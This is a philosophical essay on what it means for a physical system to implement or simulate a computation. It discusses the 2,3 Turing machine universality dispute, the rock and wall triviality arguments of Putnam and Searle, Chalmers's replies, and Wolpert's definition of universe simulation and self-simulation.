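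Smith's targets are cyclic tag systems, which repeatedly remove a symbol from the front of a string and sometimes add others at the end. These simple systems can carry out any computation. According to an outline on the Wolfram Science website, Smith connected the two-state machine to a tag system through a chain of intermediate systems, each emulating the next. But the chain works only for a number of steps that the encoding fixes in advance.

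Smith (2007) got around this limit in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* by filling the tape with an infinite series of segments. The first segment makes the machine emulate one cycle of the tag system, and later ones make it emulate two cycles, four cycles and so on, starting from the beginning each time. A mechanical rule produces each segment from the one before it without running the tag system. The resulting pattern never repeats, unlike the backgrounds earlier researchers had allowed.

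Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in *Smallest universal machine* (2007). He read Smith as showing that the machine and an encoder are universal together, and then inferring that the machine must be universal because the encoder isn't. That inference would be invalid, because two machines can be universal together even if neither is universal alone. For example, a pushdown automaton keeps its data in a stack and can reach only the top item, so it isn't universal. But two pushdown automata can simulate a Turing machine if one stores the tape to the left of the head and the other stores the tape to the right.

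*Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (Pratt, 2007) also gives an example closer to Smith's construction. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine whose tape is only about as long as its input. With two states, three symbols and ten cells of tape, it has at most 2 × 10 × 3¹⁰ = 1,180,980 configurations, so within that many steps it must halt or repeat a configuration. Running it for that many steps therefore shows whether it will ever halt. No general method can determine this for a universal machine.

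But suppose the automaton follows the rules of a universal machine until it runs out of tape, and an encoder keeps restarting it with one more cell of tape each time. If the universal machine would eventually halt, one of these runs will have enough tape to finish. The encoder only counts and the automaton isn't universal, but together they can do what a universal machine does. Pratt argued that Smith hadn't ruled out that the two-state machine was limited in the same way.

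Todd Rowland of Wolfram Research defended the proof in the same thread, emphasizing that a simple function sets up the tape and that the machine then runs on its own (Rowland 2007). He agreed that infinite tapes need some limit, since an arbitrary one could list which programs halt and so let a machine solve problems no computer can solve. But he thought Smith's tape was a natural extension of repeating backgrounds. Smith replied to Pratt that a linear bounded automaton with an unlimited supply of tape is no longer a linear bounded automaton, so the counterexample rests on contradictory assumptions.

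Van Glabbeek suspected that Smith had to run the tag system for more and more cycles to create the tape. Smith answered that his encoder was like a program that edits the text of another program without running it.

Pratt (2007), in *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy*, partly changed his mind. He accepted that a machine that manages its own restarts from a single infinite tape is less objectionable than one that somebody has to keep restarting. Two days later, he was willing to read Smith's proof this way, but still wondered why a universal machine would need to restart at all. Repeating backgrounds worried him less, because a Turing machine with a few more states could write such a background itself.

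Smith seems to be right about the linear bounded automaton, since his machine makes one uninterrupted run on one tape. Whether the tape is acceptable is less clear. Pratt's reason for tolerating repeating backgrounds doesn't clearly exclude Smith's pattern, because a larger Turing machine could write that too, though it might need many more states. The two kinds of background then differ only in degree, and neither side had a principled cutoff. The prize rules left the choice of definition to a committee, and Martin Davis, one of its members, wrote that as far as he knew no member had checked the proof. The journal *Complex Systems* eventually published the proof as *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine* (Smith 2020).

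### Which encodings and maps are allowed?

Wolfram (2007), in *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, thought the only robust restriction on a starting pattern was that setting it up shouldn't require universal computation. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether a machine is universal, but it is of little use for deciding whether a host instantiates one particular target. The four-state counter, like any program with a fixed amount of memory, isn't universal. An encoder could therefore obey Wolfram's rule and still do all the computing itself, by working out the counter's entire run in advance and writing 2, 3, 3, 0 on a tape for the host to read off.

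The state map can also do too much of the computation. Pratt had proposed a definition of universality in which a separate procedure examines the machine's run and decides whether the computation it is simulating has halted. Pratt (2007), in *Simplest universal Turing machine*, realized the next day that this definition had the same fault he had found in Smith's. The machine and the examining procedure could each be a pushdown automaton and share the work of the computation. He suggested limiting the procedure's memory to a computable function of the input's length, which would leave it enough to interpret the run but not enough to contribute to the computation.

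Smith compared nine definitions of universality and suspected that none would ever fit everyone's intuitions. The broadest allows a fixed infinite tape and requires a procedure that always finishes and can deduce any given number of steps of any Turing machine from the host's run. Smith asked whether this was too general, and it appears to be. Simulating a Turing machine for a given number of steps always finishes, so the procedure could do the simulation itself and ignore the host.

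The standard definition at least makes the map depend on the host's state, but a host can satisfy it without performing the target's computation. For example, a program might only keep a log. Its state is the list of inputs so far, and its rule adds the latest input to the end. The state map can start the counter at 2 and run it on the logged inputs, so that the log "step, hold, step" maps to 0. Adding an input to the log and then applying the map gives the same counter state as applying the map first and then giving the input to the counter. The log therefore meets the condition for every state and every input, although the logging program never adds 1 to anything. Similarly, a log of key presses and clock ticks would simulate Tetris under a map that runs Tetris on those inputs.

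None of this affects Milner's proofs of correctness, because someone who verifies a program wants to know that its results are right, and any map that establishes this will do. It doesn't affect comparisons of computing power either, as long as people agree on how to write the inputs and read the outputs. In both cases someone reads the results, and if reading them takes too much computation, the host is useless. But if computational functionalists are right, a simulated person is conscious whether or not anyone reads the host's states. If the map contains all the computation and nobody applies it, nothing has computed the target's next state.

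## Can a clever choice of labels make anything run any program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that it can. His book *Representation and Reality* offers a proof that every ordinary object that is open to its surroundings, such as a rock, implements every program that has finitely many states and no inputs. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the foundation of a theory of mind, because it would imply that rocks have minds. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the proof and replies to it.

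### A rock that counts

A version of the four-state counter without inputs moves by itself from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. A rock looks the same from 12:00 to 12:05, but its exact physical state keeps changing because its atoms vibrate and radiation reaches it from outside. Putnam argues that no ordinary object is in exactly the same state at two different times. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

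1. Cut the five minutes into five one-minute slices.
2. Group all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute into one broad state, r₁. Do the same for the other minutes to get r₂, r₃, r₄ and r₅. The groups don't overlap, because the rock never returns to an earlier exact state.
3. Label r₂ as 1, r₃ as 2 and r₄ as 3. Label both r₁ and r₅ as 0.
4. Read off the labels in order. They give 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, which is a run of the counter.

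The same method works for programs other than the counter. A game of Tetris in which nobody touches the keys would need far more slices, but we can cut the five minutes as finely as we like.

Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude "r₁ or r₅", and the line must be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. He therefore doesn't rely on the objection that "r₁ or r₅" isn't a real state of the rock. Ordinary computers also group many exact states together. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica 2023) notes that a memory cell is never perfectly charged or perfectly empty, so a continuous range of physical states represents the same bit.

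### Searle's wall

The idea is older than Putnam's proof. According to Shagrir, Ian Hinckfuss argued in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun could implement the functional organization of a human being if we categorized its states suitably. Searle claims in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that a brain runs.

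Searle doesn't prove that the wall contains such a pattern. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, notes that a reader could reasonably demand a proof, even though a typical wall has more than 10²⁵ moving atoms. Putnam meets this demand by showing how to construct the pattern with his slices.

The philosopher Jack Copeland formalized Searle's claim and called the result Searle's theorem. If an object has enough distinguishable parts, some way of labelling them makes every statement in a program's specification true. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, says this is essentially an objection Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell thought science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we can find any structure in any collection with enough members, so knowing only that the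 world has a certain structure would tell us little more than how many things there are.

In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) argues that we have to distinguish standard models of a computation from nonstandard ones. The theorem then shows only that a nonstandard model always exists, so Copeland doesn't conclude that walls run WordStar. This reading seems right, but it leaves open which labellings are standard.

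### One gate, two functions

Searle thought a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. He didn't think it would solve what he saw as the deeper problem, that somebody has to assign 0s and 1s because they are not physical features like mass. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* draws a similar distinction between arguments that trivialize the implementation relation and arguments that trivialize the conditions for telling one computation from another.

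This problem also arises for machines that everyone agrees are computing. An electronic gate might have wires that carry either 4 or 7 volts, the levels in an example by Ned Block that Searle discusses. Its output is 7 volts when both inputs are 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise.

| First input | Second input | Output | If 7 volts means 1 | If 7 volts means 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
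| 4 volts | 7 volts | 4 volts | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 7 volts | 4 volts | 4 volts | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 7 volts | 7 volts | 7 volts | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If 7 volts means 1, the gate computes AND, since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 7 volts means 0, it computes OR, since it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Stoica goes through all eight ways of labelling a device like this, with two choices for each of the three wires, and each labelling gives a different function. Four are versions of AND and four are versions of OR, and most reverse one or both inputs first.

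The same thing happens on a larger scale. If we read the two-switch program's state as a binary number, with "on" as 1, the program counts 0, 1, 2, 3, 0. If we read "off" as 1 instead, it counts 3, 2, 1, 0, 3.

A functionalist can accept this without much trouble, because counting up and counting down are the same pattern, a ring of four states, with different names for the states. If a mind depends only on the pattern, the names don't matter. But the pattern alone then can't settle whether the machine is storing a 1 or a 2, so the functionalist would need to look at what the machine is connected to. This defence doesn't work for the rock, because there the labels create the pattern as well as naming its parts.

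In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill used a similar case to criticize a theory of rational decision that relies on facts about which algorithm an agent is running. Two calculators give the same answers but with opposite signs, so when somebody enters 2 + 2, one displays 4 and the other displays −4. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the second calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign. If the people who use it write −4 for the number that we write as 4, it only adds. We couldn't find out which description is correct by examining the calculator's circuits, because they are the same either way.

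### Does one run contain every other run?

Stoica makes the much stronger claim that a computer working on one input is also working on all the others. He assumes that the program keeps its input and its result in memory and that the machine has a clock that never repeats a reading. Runs from different inputs then have no states in common. If the input has n bits, there are 2ⁿ possible runs, and we can relabel the machine by swapping the states of any two runs at each moment. The relabelled states still follow the program's rule. For any two inputs, at least (2ⁿ − 2)! relabellings turn the run for one into the run for the other.

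In Stoica's demonstration, two friends want to divide three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. His program takes one proposed division and calculates the difference between the friends' totals. He deliberately runs it on the worst division, in which one friend gets everything and the difference is 60 cents. He then obtains the result for any other division by applying a transformation to the program's final state.

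For these coins, the transformation subtracts twice the value of the coins that change hands. If the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin move to the other friend, the difference becomes 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so this division is fair. The arithmetic is correct, but the transformation has to include the values of the coins and add up the ones that move, which is the kind of work that the program was supposed to do.

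How much the original run helps with another division depends on how many coins that division moves. Suppose there are a million coins. If the new division moves only one, its result can be found from the original difference with a single subtraction, instead of the million or so additions needed to start again. But most divisions move about half the coins, and these need about half a million additions even with the original result.

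Stoica acknowledges that the transformation, though applied in one step, is equivalent to undoing the run and repeating it for another input, and that reading out all the results would take time proportional to 2ⁿ. He still thinks the other computations happened in encrypted form, and compares them to the processing of encrypted data by servers that never decrypt it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the owner of such data can use the same key whatever calculation the server carried out, while Stoica's transformation depends on the calculation and contains the list of coins.

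He argues from the theorem that the mind isn't a computation. If it were, he says, a brain would support a separate mind for every relabelling, and nearly all of these minds would hold wildly inconsistent beliefs. Anyone who finds their own beliefs mostly consistent would have to be extraordinarily lucky. This argument works only if every relabelling that follows the program's rule counts equally, so functionalists can avoid his conclusion if they can justify a limit on which labels are allowed.

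### Lawful transitions

Chalmers requires the labels to fit what the system would reliably do, and to cover states that the run never reached. The rock's labels fit only one history. If someone had opened a window at 12:02, the rock might have cooled and entered states outside r₃, and nothing would have ensured the move from 1 to 2. Putnam argues that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's later states from its present one. But this calculation also uses the conditions outside the rock during the later period, so Chalmers replies that the present state alone doesn't determine the next one.

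These conditions exclude Putnam's rock, but Chalmers shows that a rock can satisfy them if it also has a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays wherever somebody sets it. Suppose that a program contains the counter's ring of four states and a separate pair of states, A and B, that alternate. We label the clock's successive states 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and so on when the dial is at its first position, and A, B, A, B and so on when it is at its second. Every transition in the program then corresponds to a reliable transition in the rock, as long as the clock never runs out of states. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain a clock and a dial, and suggests that marks on a rock could serve as the dial.

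He concludes that programs without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each of their states has only one possible successor. Putnam argued separately that a system with inputs and outputs implements every program that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If so, functionalism turns into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways.

Chalmers finds that Putnam's argument fails as stated, because the labelled states needn't respond to a changed input. The argument succeeds if the system has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. For example, one program outputs 0 for every input, while another checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and an input record added, the first program implements the second under a suitable labelling. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid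 it for programs whose states have no internal structure.

Lawfulness also doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because the gate responds to its inputs just as reliably under either label. The requirement also needs a threshold, because any real computer would fail under some conditions, such as a fire. Chalmers leaves open whether to make an exception for extraordinary circumstances.

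Schweizer thinks the requirement excludes too much. He works through a small Turing machine by hand, drawing the tape at each step as the machine changes 01100 to 01110, and then types the same sequence into Microsoft Word. Although no drawing causes the next, he counts the sequence as an implementation because it follows the program's rules. This is a fair point against anyone who looks for causes on the paper alone. But the person holding the pencil reads each drawing before making the next, and would have drawn something different if the tape had been different, so the person and the paper together do have lawful transitions. The typed sequence is harder to defend as an implementation because it is closer to a recording.

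### Independent parts

Chalmers's main reply is to require more structure. He describes a state as a list of components, each with its own value, and requires a separate region of the physical system for each component. The regions must affect one another as the program specifies. A program whose states have this form is a combinatorial state automaton.

The two-switch program shows why this is so much stricter. Suppose both switches start off, and we try to implement the program with two regions that each keep only a log of the inputs so far. We label each region's log "on" or "off" according to where its switch would be after those inputs. This works while the two logs are the same. But independent parts can be in any combination of states, so the left region's log could be "flip" while the right region's is "flip, flip". According to the labels, both switches are then off, so "carry" should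 turn the left switch on. The left region only adds "carry" to its log, which becomes "flip, carry". We have already labelled that log "off", because "carry" does nothing after a single flip.

We could repair this by making each region copy the contents of every region at every step, so that no information is missing, but the regions would then grow very quickly. Chalmers calculates that with three components, each region would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. A program complex enough for a mind would have many more components, and its false implementation would outgrow the universe within the number of steps a brain completes in a fraction of a second.

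So Chalmers can exclude the rock, and every false implementation that could physically exist, as long as the program is complex. He admits that the enormous copying system still satisfies his definition, and thinks a better definition would exclude it. He suggests it might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't say exactly what "uniform" means.

The gate remains ambiguous, because its three wires are separate regions under both labellings and reversing the labels on any of them doesn't change the causal connections. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one program. He doesn't see this as a threat, because whether a system implements a particular complex program is still an objective question, and the answer is usually no. Shagrir is more worried about systems that implement several complex programs at once. If running the right program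 is enough to have a mind, such a system might have several different minds, and he asks whether any theory of implementation can prevent this.

We now have to choose what counts as a separate part. Modern computers use virtual memory, which moves data to wherever there is free space, so a component of a program may have no fixed region of memory. This affects the emulated Elektronika in the MacBook. Chalmers suggests handling such cases in two stages. The physical machine directly implements a complicated program, and that program stands in a suitable mathematical relation to the simpler one. But a definition of instantiation has to specify which relations are suitable. If it allows any map that fits, the problem of clever labels returns at the second stage.

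Stoica objects to the whole strategy. He argues that if a host had to have the same internal structure as its target, no machine could be universal, because a universal machine simulates others with more symbols or more internal states than it has. This argument works against a demand for matching parts at every level, but less well against the two-stage version, which a universal machine could satisfy if the relation between programs allowed for encodings. Sprevak credits Chalmers with great progress, but argues that Chalmers's account still isn't general enough, leaves some important relations unclear and doesn't block the triviality arguments.

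### What the parts are for

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has done the most to develop mechanistic accounts of computation, which start from what a system's parts do and what they are for. On his view, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process something, such as voltages, according to a rule that could equally apply to other materials. Neither a rock nor Searle's wall has such a function, however we label them. In later work, Piccinini and Neal Anderson also looked for stricter conditions on the mapping, so that the physical system rather than the mapping supplies the structure of the computation.

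A mechanistic account can also be applied to MacAskill's calculators. If the manufacturer built the second calculator for people who write positive numbers with a minus sign, then its function is to add. The gate is harder. Its designer may have used it as an AND gate, but another designer could put an identical gate into an identical circuit and think of it as OR, and the gate would do the same job in both machines. A mechanist could answer that the gate's function is only to produce 7 volts when both inputs are at 7 volts, and that AND and OR are two descriptions of it. That seems sensible, but it removes the ambiguity by leaving unspecified which logical function the gate computes.

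The difficulty is that we have to decide where functions come from. If they come from designers, a computer that formed by chance would compute nothing, even if it were atom for atom identical to a MacBook. If they come from evolution, a brain that formed by chance would compute nothing either. A functionalist would have to say that such a brain had no mind, or give up the part of the mechanistic account that excludes the rock. Schweizer adds that many of his criticisms of causal accounts, including the pencil-and-paper example, apply to mechanistic ones too.

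### Cheap labels

Another approach is to limit how much computation the labelling may involve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes this kind of restriction and illustrates it with a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. We encode a chess position in the water at the top, let the water fall, and read a good move from the water at the bottom. Some labelling gives the right move for every position, but to apply it we would have to work out the move ourselves, and the waterfall wouldn't make this any faster. If the labelling must take much less computation than the program, the waterfall doesn't play chess. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* also argues that these thought experiments fail on grounds of computational complexity.

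The restriction handles several other cases well. It excludes the logging program, whose map has to do all the computation involved in running Tetris. It excludes most of Stoica's alternative computations, though it might admit the divisions that move only one coin out of a million. It still allows emulators, since finding the Elektronika's memory inside the MacBook's takes much less computation than running Tetris for an hour.

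Small programs are hard to judge by how much work the labelling takes. Reading the state of a genuine four-state counter can take as much work as adding 1 to it, so a labelling could hardly take much less work than the program. Computer scientists usually measure complexity by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger, but a particular run of a particular program has a fixed size. We would also have to count the work of preparing the labels, because somebody who had already run the counter could write "r₁ is 0, r₂ is 1" on a card, and reading the card would take very little work.

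Limiting how much computation a map may do doesn't remove the gate's ambiguity, since swapping 0 and 1 takes almost none. There is also no obvious place to set the limit. A map that does 1 per cent of the program's work seems acceptable and one that does all of it doesn't, but it is unclear what to say about 30 per cent. This is a problem for a functionalist who thinks that a simulated person either is or isn't conscious, though it matters little to a chess player, who can treat the waterfall as more or less useful. Such a functionalist would also have to explain why the presence of a mind should depend on how hard its states are to decode, especially if nobody tries to decode them.

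### Letting people choose the labels

Some philosophers accept that the labels depend on people. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account, under which a rock can implement a program as truly as a laptop can. But he thinks treating a laptop as a computer greatly improves our predictions of what it will do next, while treating a rock as one helps very little. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if everything implements everything, claims about implementation need not be trivial, because we normally make them relative to a way of describing the system that the context supplies. Once we have agreed that 7 volts means 1, the gate computes AND, and changing the labels afterwards can't turn it into an OR gate.

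This is probably an accurate account of how engineers talk. It deals with the gate better than any of the stricter definitions, and it excludes the rock in practice, because nobody has a use for the rock's labels. But it fails the test that the verdict shouldn't depend on an observer's labels. Other theorists want to avoid that dependence. Kanai and Ma, for instance, require the states to be the system's own.

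Sprevak thinks the triviality arguments make the plain mapping account untenable. He compares them to sceptical arguments about knowledge, which forced philosophers to say more exactly what knowledge is. For a science of the mind, an adequate account of implementation should be clear, block the triviality arguments, and explain implementation without mentioning anything mental. The plain mapping account is clear and mentions nothing mental, but it doesn't block the triviality arguments. An account that relies on people's interests fails the last condition. If a brain has a mind because it implements a certain program, and it implements that program only because somebody finds the description useful, then a mind must already exist before the brain can have one.

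## Is it enough to produce the right final state?

A state map has to follow the target from one state to the next. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proposes a definition that requires only the correct result. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is running on a computer, perhaps one built by beings in another universe. Wolpert says earlier writers on the hypothesis never formally defined "simulation". Computer scientists have a definition for systems that move from state to state, but he thinks it doesn't describe what people mean by "simulation" in this hypothesis.

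### A definition for whole universes

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and an environment, which is everything else. The environment has finitely many states, while the computer's memory can hold a string of bits of any length. Time moves in steps, and g(t, w, n) is the state of the whole universe after t steps if the environment starts in state w and the memory in state n. The target universe has its own rule, g′, and its own starting states, w′ and n′.

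The host universe simulates the target universe if, for every starting state of the target and every length of time Δt′, some setting of the host leads its memory to hold a description of the state that the target would have reached. A setting consists of a starting state ω for the host's environment, a starting state η for its memory, and a time τ by which the answer is ready. The condition is

g(t, ω, η)_N = ⟨g′(Δt′, w′, n′)⟩, for every t ≥ τ.

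The subscript N denotes the memory's part of the host's state, and the angle brackets denote a description written as a bit string. All three parts of the setting may depend on Δt′, w′ and n′. Wolpert normally assumes that a program could compute these parts, but otherwise doesn't restrict them.

He uses "universe" to mean any part of one that we choose to model, so we can apply the definition to small programs. If the version of the four-state counter that moves by itself starts at 2, it goes through 3 and 0 and reaches 1 after three moves. A laptop could go through the same states, or it could add 3 to 2, divide by 4 and keep the remainder, 1. Both methods meet the condition, because it applies only to the memory after the work is over.

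The definition excludes an exact copy of the counter, even though running an exact copy is the clearest case of instantiation. The memory must stay the same from τ onwards, which Wolpert explains as a requirement that the computer halt when it has finished, but the copy would move on from 1 to 2. An ordinary emulator also fails, because it runs until somebody switches it off, though an emulator with a timer could pass.

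The definition is very permissive in other ways. Wolpert imagines "super-aliens" who run the host computer and live in its environment. They may feed it information, overwrite its program halfway through, or use a different program for each length of time.

Wolpert also describes two variants. In a free simulation, the memory's starting state η doesn't depend on w′, the starting state of the target's environment. This resembles loading a program onto a laptop before it reads in the details of the environment. In a trajectory-simulation, the computer has to output the target's states at a list of times instead of one. He mostly sets this variant aside, but says his results still hold for it with minor changes in terminology.

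### A universe that simulates itself

Wolpert's proofs rest mainly on two assumptions. The physical Church–Turing thesis, as he defines it, is that a program could calculate the universe's state at any later time. The reverse thesis is that the universe contains a computer that can run any program. If the reverse thesis holds in one universe and the ordinary thesis holds in another, the first universe can simulate the second by running the program that calculates g′.

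It is less obvious that a universe could simulate itself. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) raises the worry that an accurate simulation of a universe would contain a species running its own simulation, and so on. A computer that had to complete every level would never finish. The computer also has to predict the effects of its own program, so we seem to need the program before we can write it.

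Wolpert deals with the circularity using Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable function Q with two inputs, the theorem guarantees a program e that outputs Q(x, e) when it receives x. In effect, we can write a program as if it already had its own text. If we give every program a number, the proof takes three steps.

1. Let S(t) be the number of a program that receives x and then runs program t on the pair (t, x). Finding S(t) from t is routine editing.
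2. Let k be the number of a program that receives a pair (t, x) and outputs Q(x, S(t)).
3. Let e be S(k). When program e receives x, it runs program k on (k, x), which outputs Q(x, S(k)). Since S(k) is e, this is Q(x, e).

To apply the theorem, we fix a length of time Δt and let Q(w, n) be g(Δt, w, n), the state our universe reaches if its computer starts with program n. The theorem gives a program n* that receives w and outputs g(Δt, w, n*). If we load n* and let the computer read the state of its surroundings, it will eventually output the state that our universe, with n* in its computer, reached at time Δt. The same program works for every w, so the simulation is free. This result, the self-simulation lemma, requires a stricter "pristine" form of the reverse thesis, in which the memory starts with only the program and the environment supplies the data.

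Wolpert also proves that the computer can't finish by Δt. If it did, its memory at Δt would contain a description of the whole universe at Δt, including that same memory. A description of the memory and the environment together is longer than the memory alone, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. (This assumes a way of writing descriptions that always adds some length, as ordinary ones do.)

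The delay also removes the worry about the hierarchy. Suppose the computer calculates the first hour step by step. It has to include its own work on the calculation, which was still unfinished when that hour ended. The simulated computer therefore gets through less than an hour of its own simulation, the one inside that gets through less still, and after finitely many levels there is nothing left to simulate. No single calculation of this kind needs the infinite regress of copies that Wolpert describes.

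In an earlier version of the paper, *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) concludes that there would be two identical instances of us, and that asking which is "really us" is meaningless because no experiment could show which we were. He thinks this would be true even if the simulation were encrypted. People watching the simulation would see it lag behind them, but the people inside it couldn't notice.

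The self-simulation lemma shows that the computer's memory will eventually hold an accurate description of us at time Δt. This doesn't by itself establish that the second instance exists. Whether anybody in the computer lived through the time before Δt depends on how the computer arrived at the description, which the definition doesn't specify.

### Cheating

Wolpert gives several examples of self-simulation that he regards as cheating. In the most blatant one, the computer stays blank until Δt and then copies the state of its environment. Because the memory was blank at Δt, the environment's state fully described the universe at that moment. The computer therefore meets the condition, but only by recording the state, without computing it.

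Wolpert introduces shielding to exclude this. A shielded computer may read the state of its environment at the start, but after some early moment the environment has no effect on it. The computer then has to compute later states itself.

A shielded computer can still postpone the computation. Suppose the environment is the self-moving counter, starting at 2, and we want the state of the universe after three steps. The memory starts with three numbers: the length of time, the environment's starting state, and a count of the steps so far. The computer only counts until the three steps are over. The table leaves out the time needed to read the environment and a few internal details that the computer also has to record.

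| Time | Environment | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3, 2, 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Later | (no longer matters) | 3, 2, 3, 1 |

After time 3, the computer calculates from the starting state that the environment must have been at 1, and adds this to its memory. The last row then describes the whole universe at time 3, when the memory was 3, 2, 3 and the environment was 1.

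Wolpert calls this a milder kind of cheating, because the computer predicts nothing while it counts. But it seems to pose little problem for instantiation, since the computer does eventually calculate the environment's later state from its earlier one, and could do so step by step. The computer's description of itself takes little work, because it is programmed to be doing almost nothing at the relevant time.

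In another example, the computer is busy throughout. It copies the environment's starting state, then calculates the state the environment had reached by the time the copying finished. When that calculation ends, it calculates the environment's state at that moment, and so on. It never erases earlier results, so its memory after each calculation describes the whole universe as it was when that calculation began. The computer produces states of the universe in the right order without further input from outside, but it skips the moments in between. Shielding doesn't prevent this, though Wolpert points out that the trick works only for some future times.

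### A memory that never changes

A simpler case, which Wolpert doesn't discuss, causes more trouble for the definition. Suppose the host's memory never changes, so that whatever somebody writes in it at the start stays there forever. For each question about the target, choose the starting state

η = ⟨g′(Δt′, w′, n′)⟩.

With this choice of η, we write the answer into the memory at the start. Wolpert allows this, because η can be any computable function of Δt′, w′ and n′, and g′ is computable. The memory then holds the right description at every moment, so the host meets the definition. To simulate three moves of the counter from 2, for example, we write 1 and leave it alone. Shielding the memory makes no difference, because it never responds to the environment.

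The same host simulates every universe that has a computable rule. It is as idle as a stone with room for an inscription, so counting it as a simulator fails the test that idle objects shouldn't count. The host even satisfies Wolpert's formal statement of the reverse thesis, which is supposed to say that a universe contains a universal computer, because we can write the output of any program in its memory for any input on which the program finishes. But the host fails the pristine form, so it doesn't affect the self-simulation lemma.

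Free simulation excludes the stone. If η can't depend on where the target's environment starts, a single inscription has to be right for every starting state. But three moves take the counter from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so no single inscription is right for all four.

However, free simulation restricts only the memory, so we could write the answer on a card in the host's environment and have the computer copy it in its first step. Wolpert's environments are finite, so the card can't hold answers of unlimited length, but it can hold the counter's answer.

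Suppose we close this gap too by requiring the host's environment to start in state w′, as in the self-simulation lemma. We can then fill the memory with a table of answers. For three moves of the counter, the table maps 0 to 3, 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2. The computer reads the starting state from its environment, keeps the matching answer and erases the rest. This works for every target with a computable rule, because the target's environment has finitely many starting states and η may still differ for each Δt′ and n′. So free simulation still admits a lookup table that somebody else has worked out, although it rules out an inscription.

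We could try to exclude tables by requiring one program for all lengths of time, with Δt′ as an input. A finite table can't cover unlimited times unless the target repeats itself, as the counter does. For other reasons, Wolpert considers making Δt part of the computer's starting state. He rejects the idea because the recursion theorem would then fix the length of time along with the program, and the universe couldn't simulate itself up to a time of our choosing. If we excluded tables this way, his proof of self-simulation would therefore no longer work.

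Trajectory-simulation doesn't help much either. The inscription would have to list the states 3, 0 and 1 rather than only 1, but it still wouldn't be a run of the program.

We also can't easily relax the definition to admit running copies. Suppose the memory has to hold the right answer only at time τ and may change afterwards. The second counter now passes, but so does the endlessly counting program that Hal worried about in 1999, because we can choose τ to be the moment it reaches the number that stands for the target's state. This even counts as free simulation, since η is the same every time.

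In all these cases the setting does the computing, just as the state map did for the program that only kept a log. But in Wolpert's own proofs that one universe can simulate another, the setting only passes a program and its data to the host, which does the computing. A limit on how much computation the setting may involve would probably exclude the stone, and Wolpert suggests studying the resources needed to compute each part of a setting. Limiting only the host's running time wouldn't help, because an inscription is ready immediately.

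His example of a physical universe that contains a universal computer has a similar weakness. The universe consists of point masses moving under gravity along paths that never cross. Each starting arrangement of the masses stands for a starting state of a universal Turing machine, and later arrangements stand for that machine's later states. But gravity only moves the masses, and somebody has to run the Turing machine to find out what each arrangement stands for. The example is very close to Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial. The motion of the masses corresponds to the clock, and their starting arrangement corresponds to the dial.

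### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem, which is about properties of the functions that programs compute. If some of these functions have a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Wolpert concludes that no algorithm can decide for every universe whether that universe can simulate a given target, whether it can simulate itself, or whether it obeys the reverse thesis.

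He draws some strange consequences. For example, our universe might be simulating itself accurately only up to some future time, when the simulating and simulated versions of us would "split". He thinks we could never rule this out.

His result that no algorithm can decide which universes a fixed host can simulate is less striking than it sounds. He had already shown that a host with a universal computer can simulate every universe with a computable rule. For such a host, the only thing left to decide is whether a given program always finishes, and so describes a universe at all.

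The stone gives a clearer example of undecidability. For any program p, we can define a host whose memory stays the same for as long as p would run, then goes blank. If p never finishes, the memory never changes and the host simulates the counter under Wolpert's definition. If p finishes, the inscription disappears and the host fails to simulate the counter. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it finishes, so no algorithm can tell for every such host whether it simulates the counter.

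Undecidability is a different failure from not having a definition. We know what it means for p to finish, and either it does or it doesn't. We can also settle many cases. For example, if p adds 2 and 2 and then stops, the host fails. A functionalist could accept a definition with undecidable cases, because there could be an objective fact about whether a machine has a mind even without a general method for finding it out.

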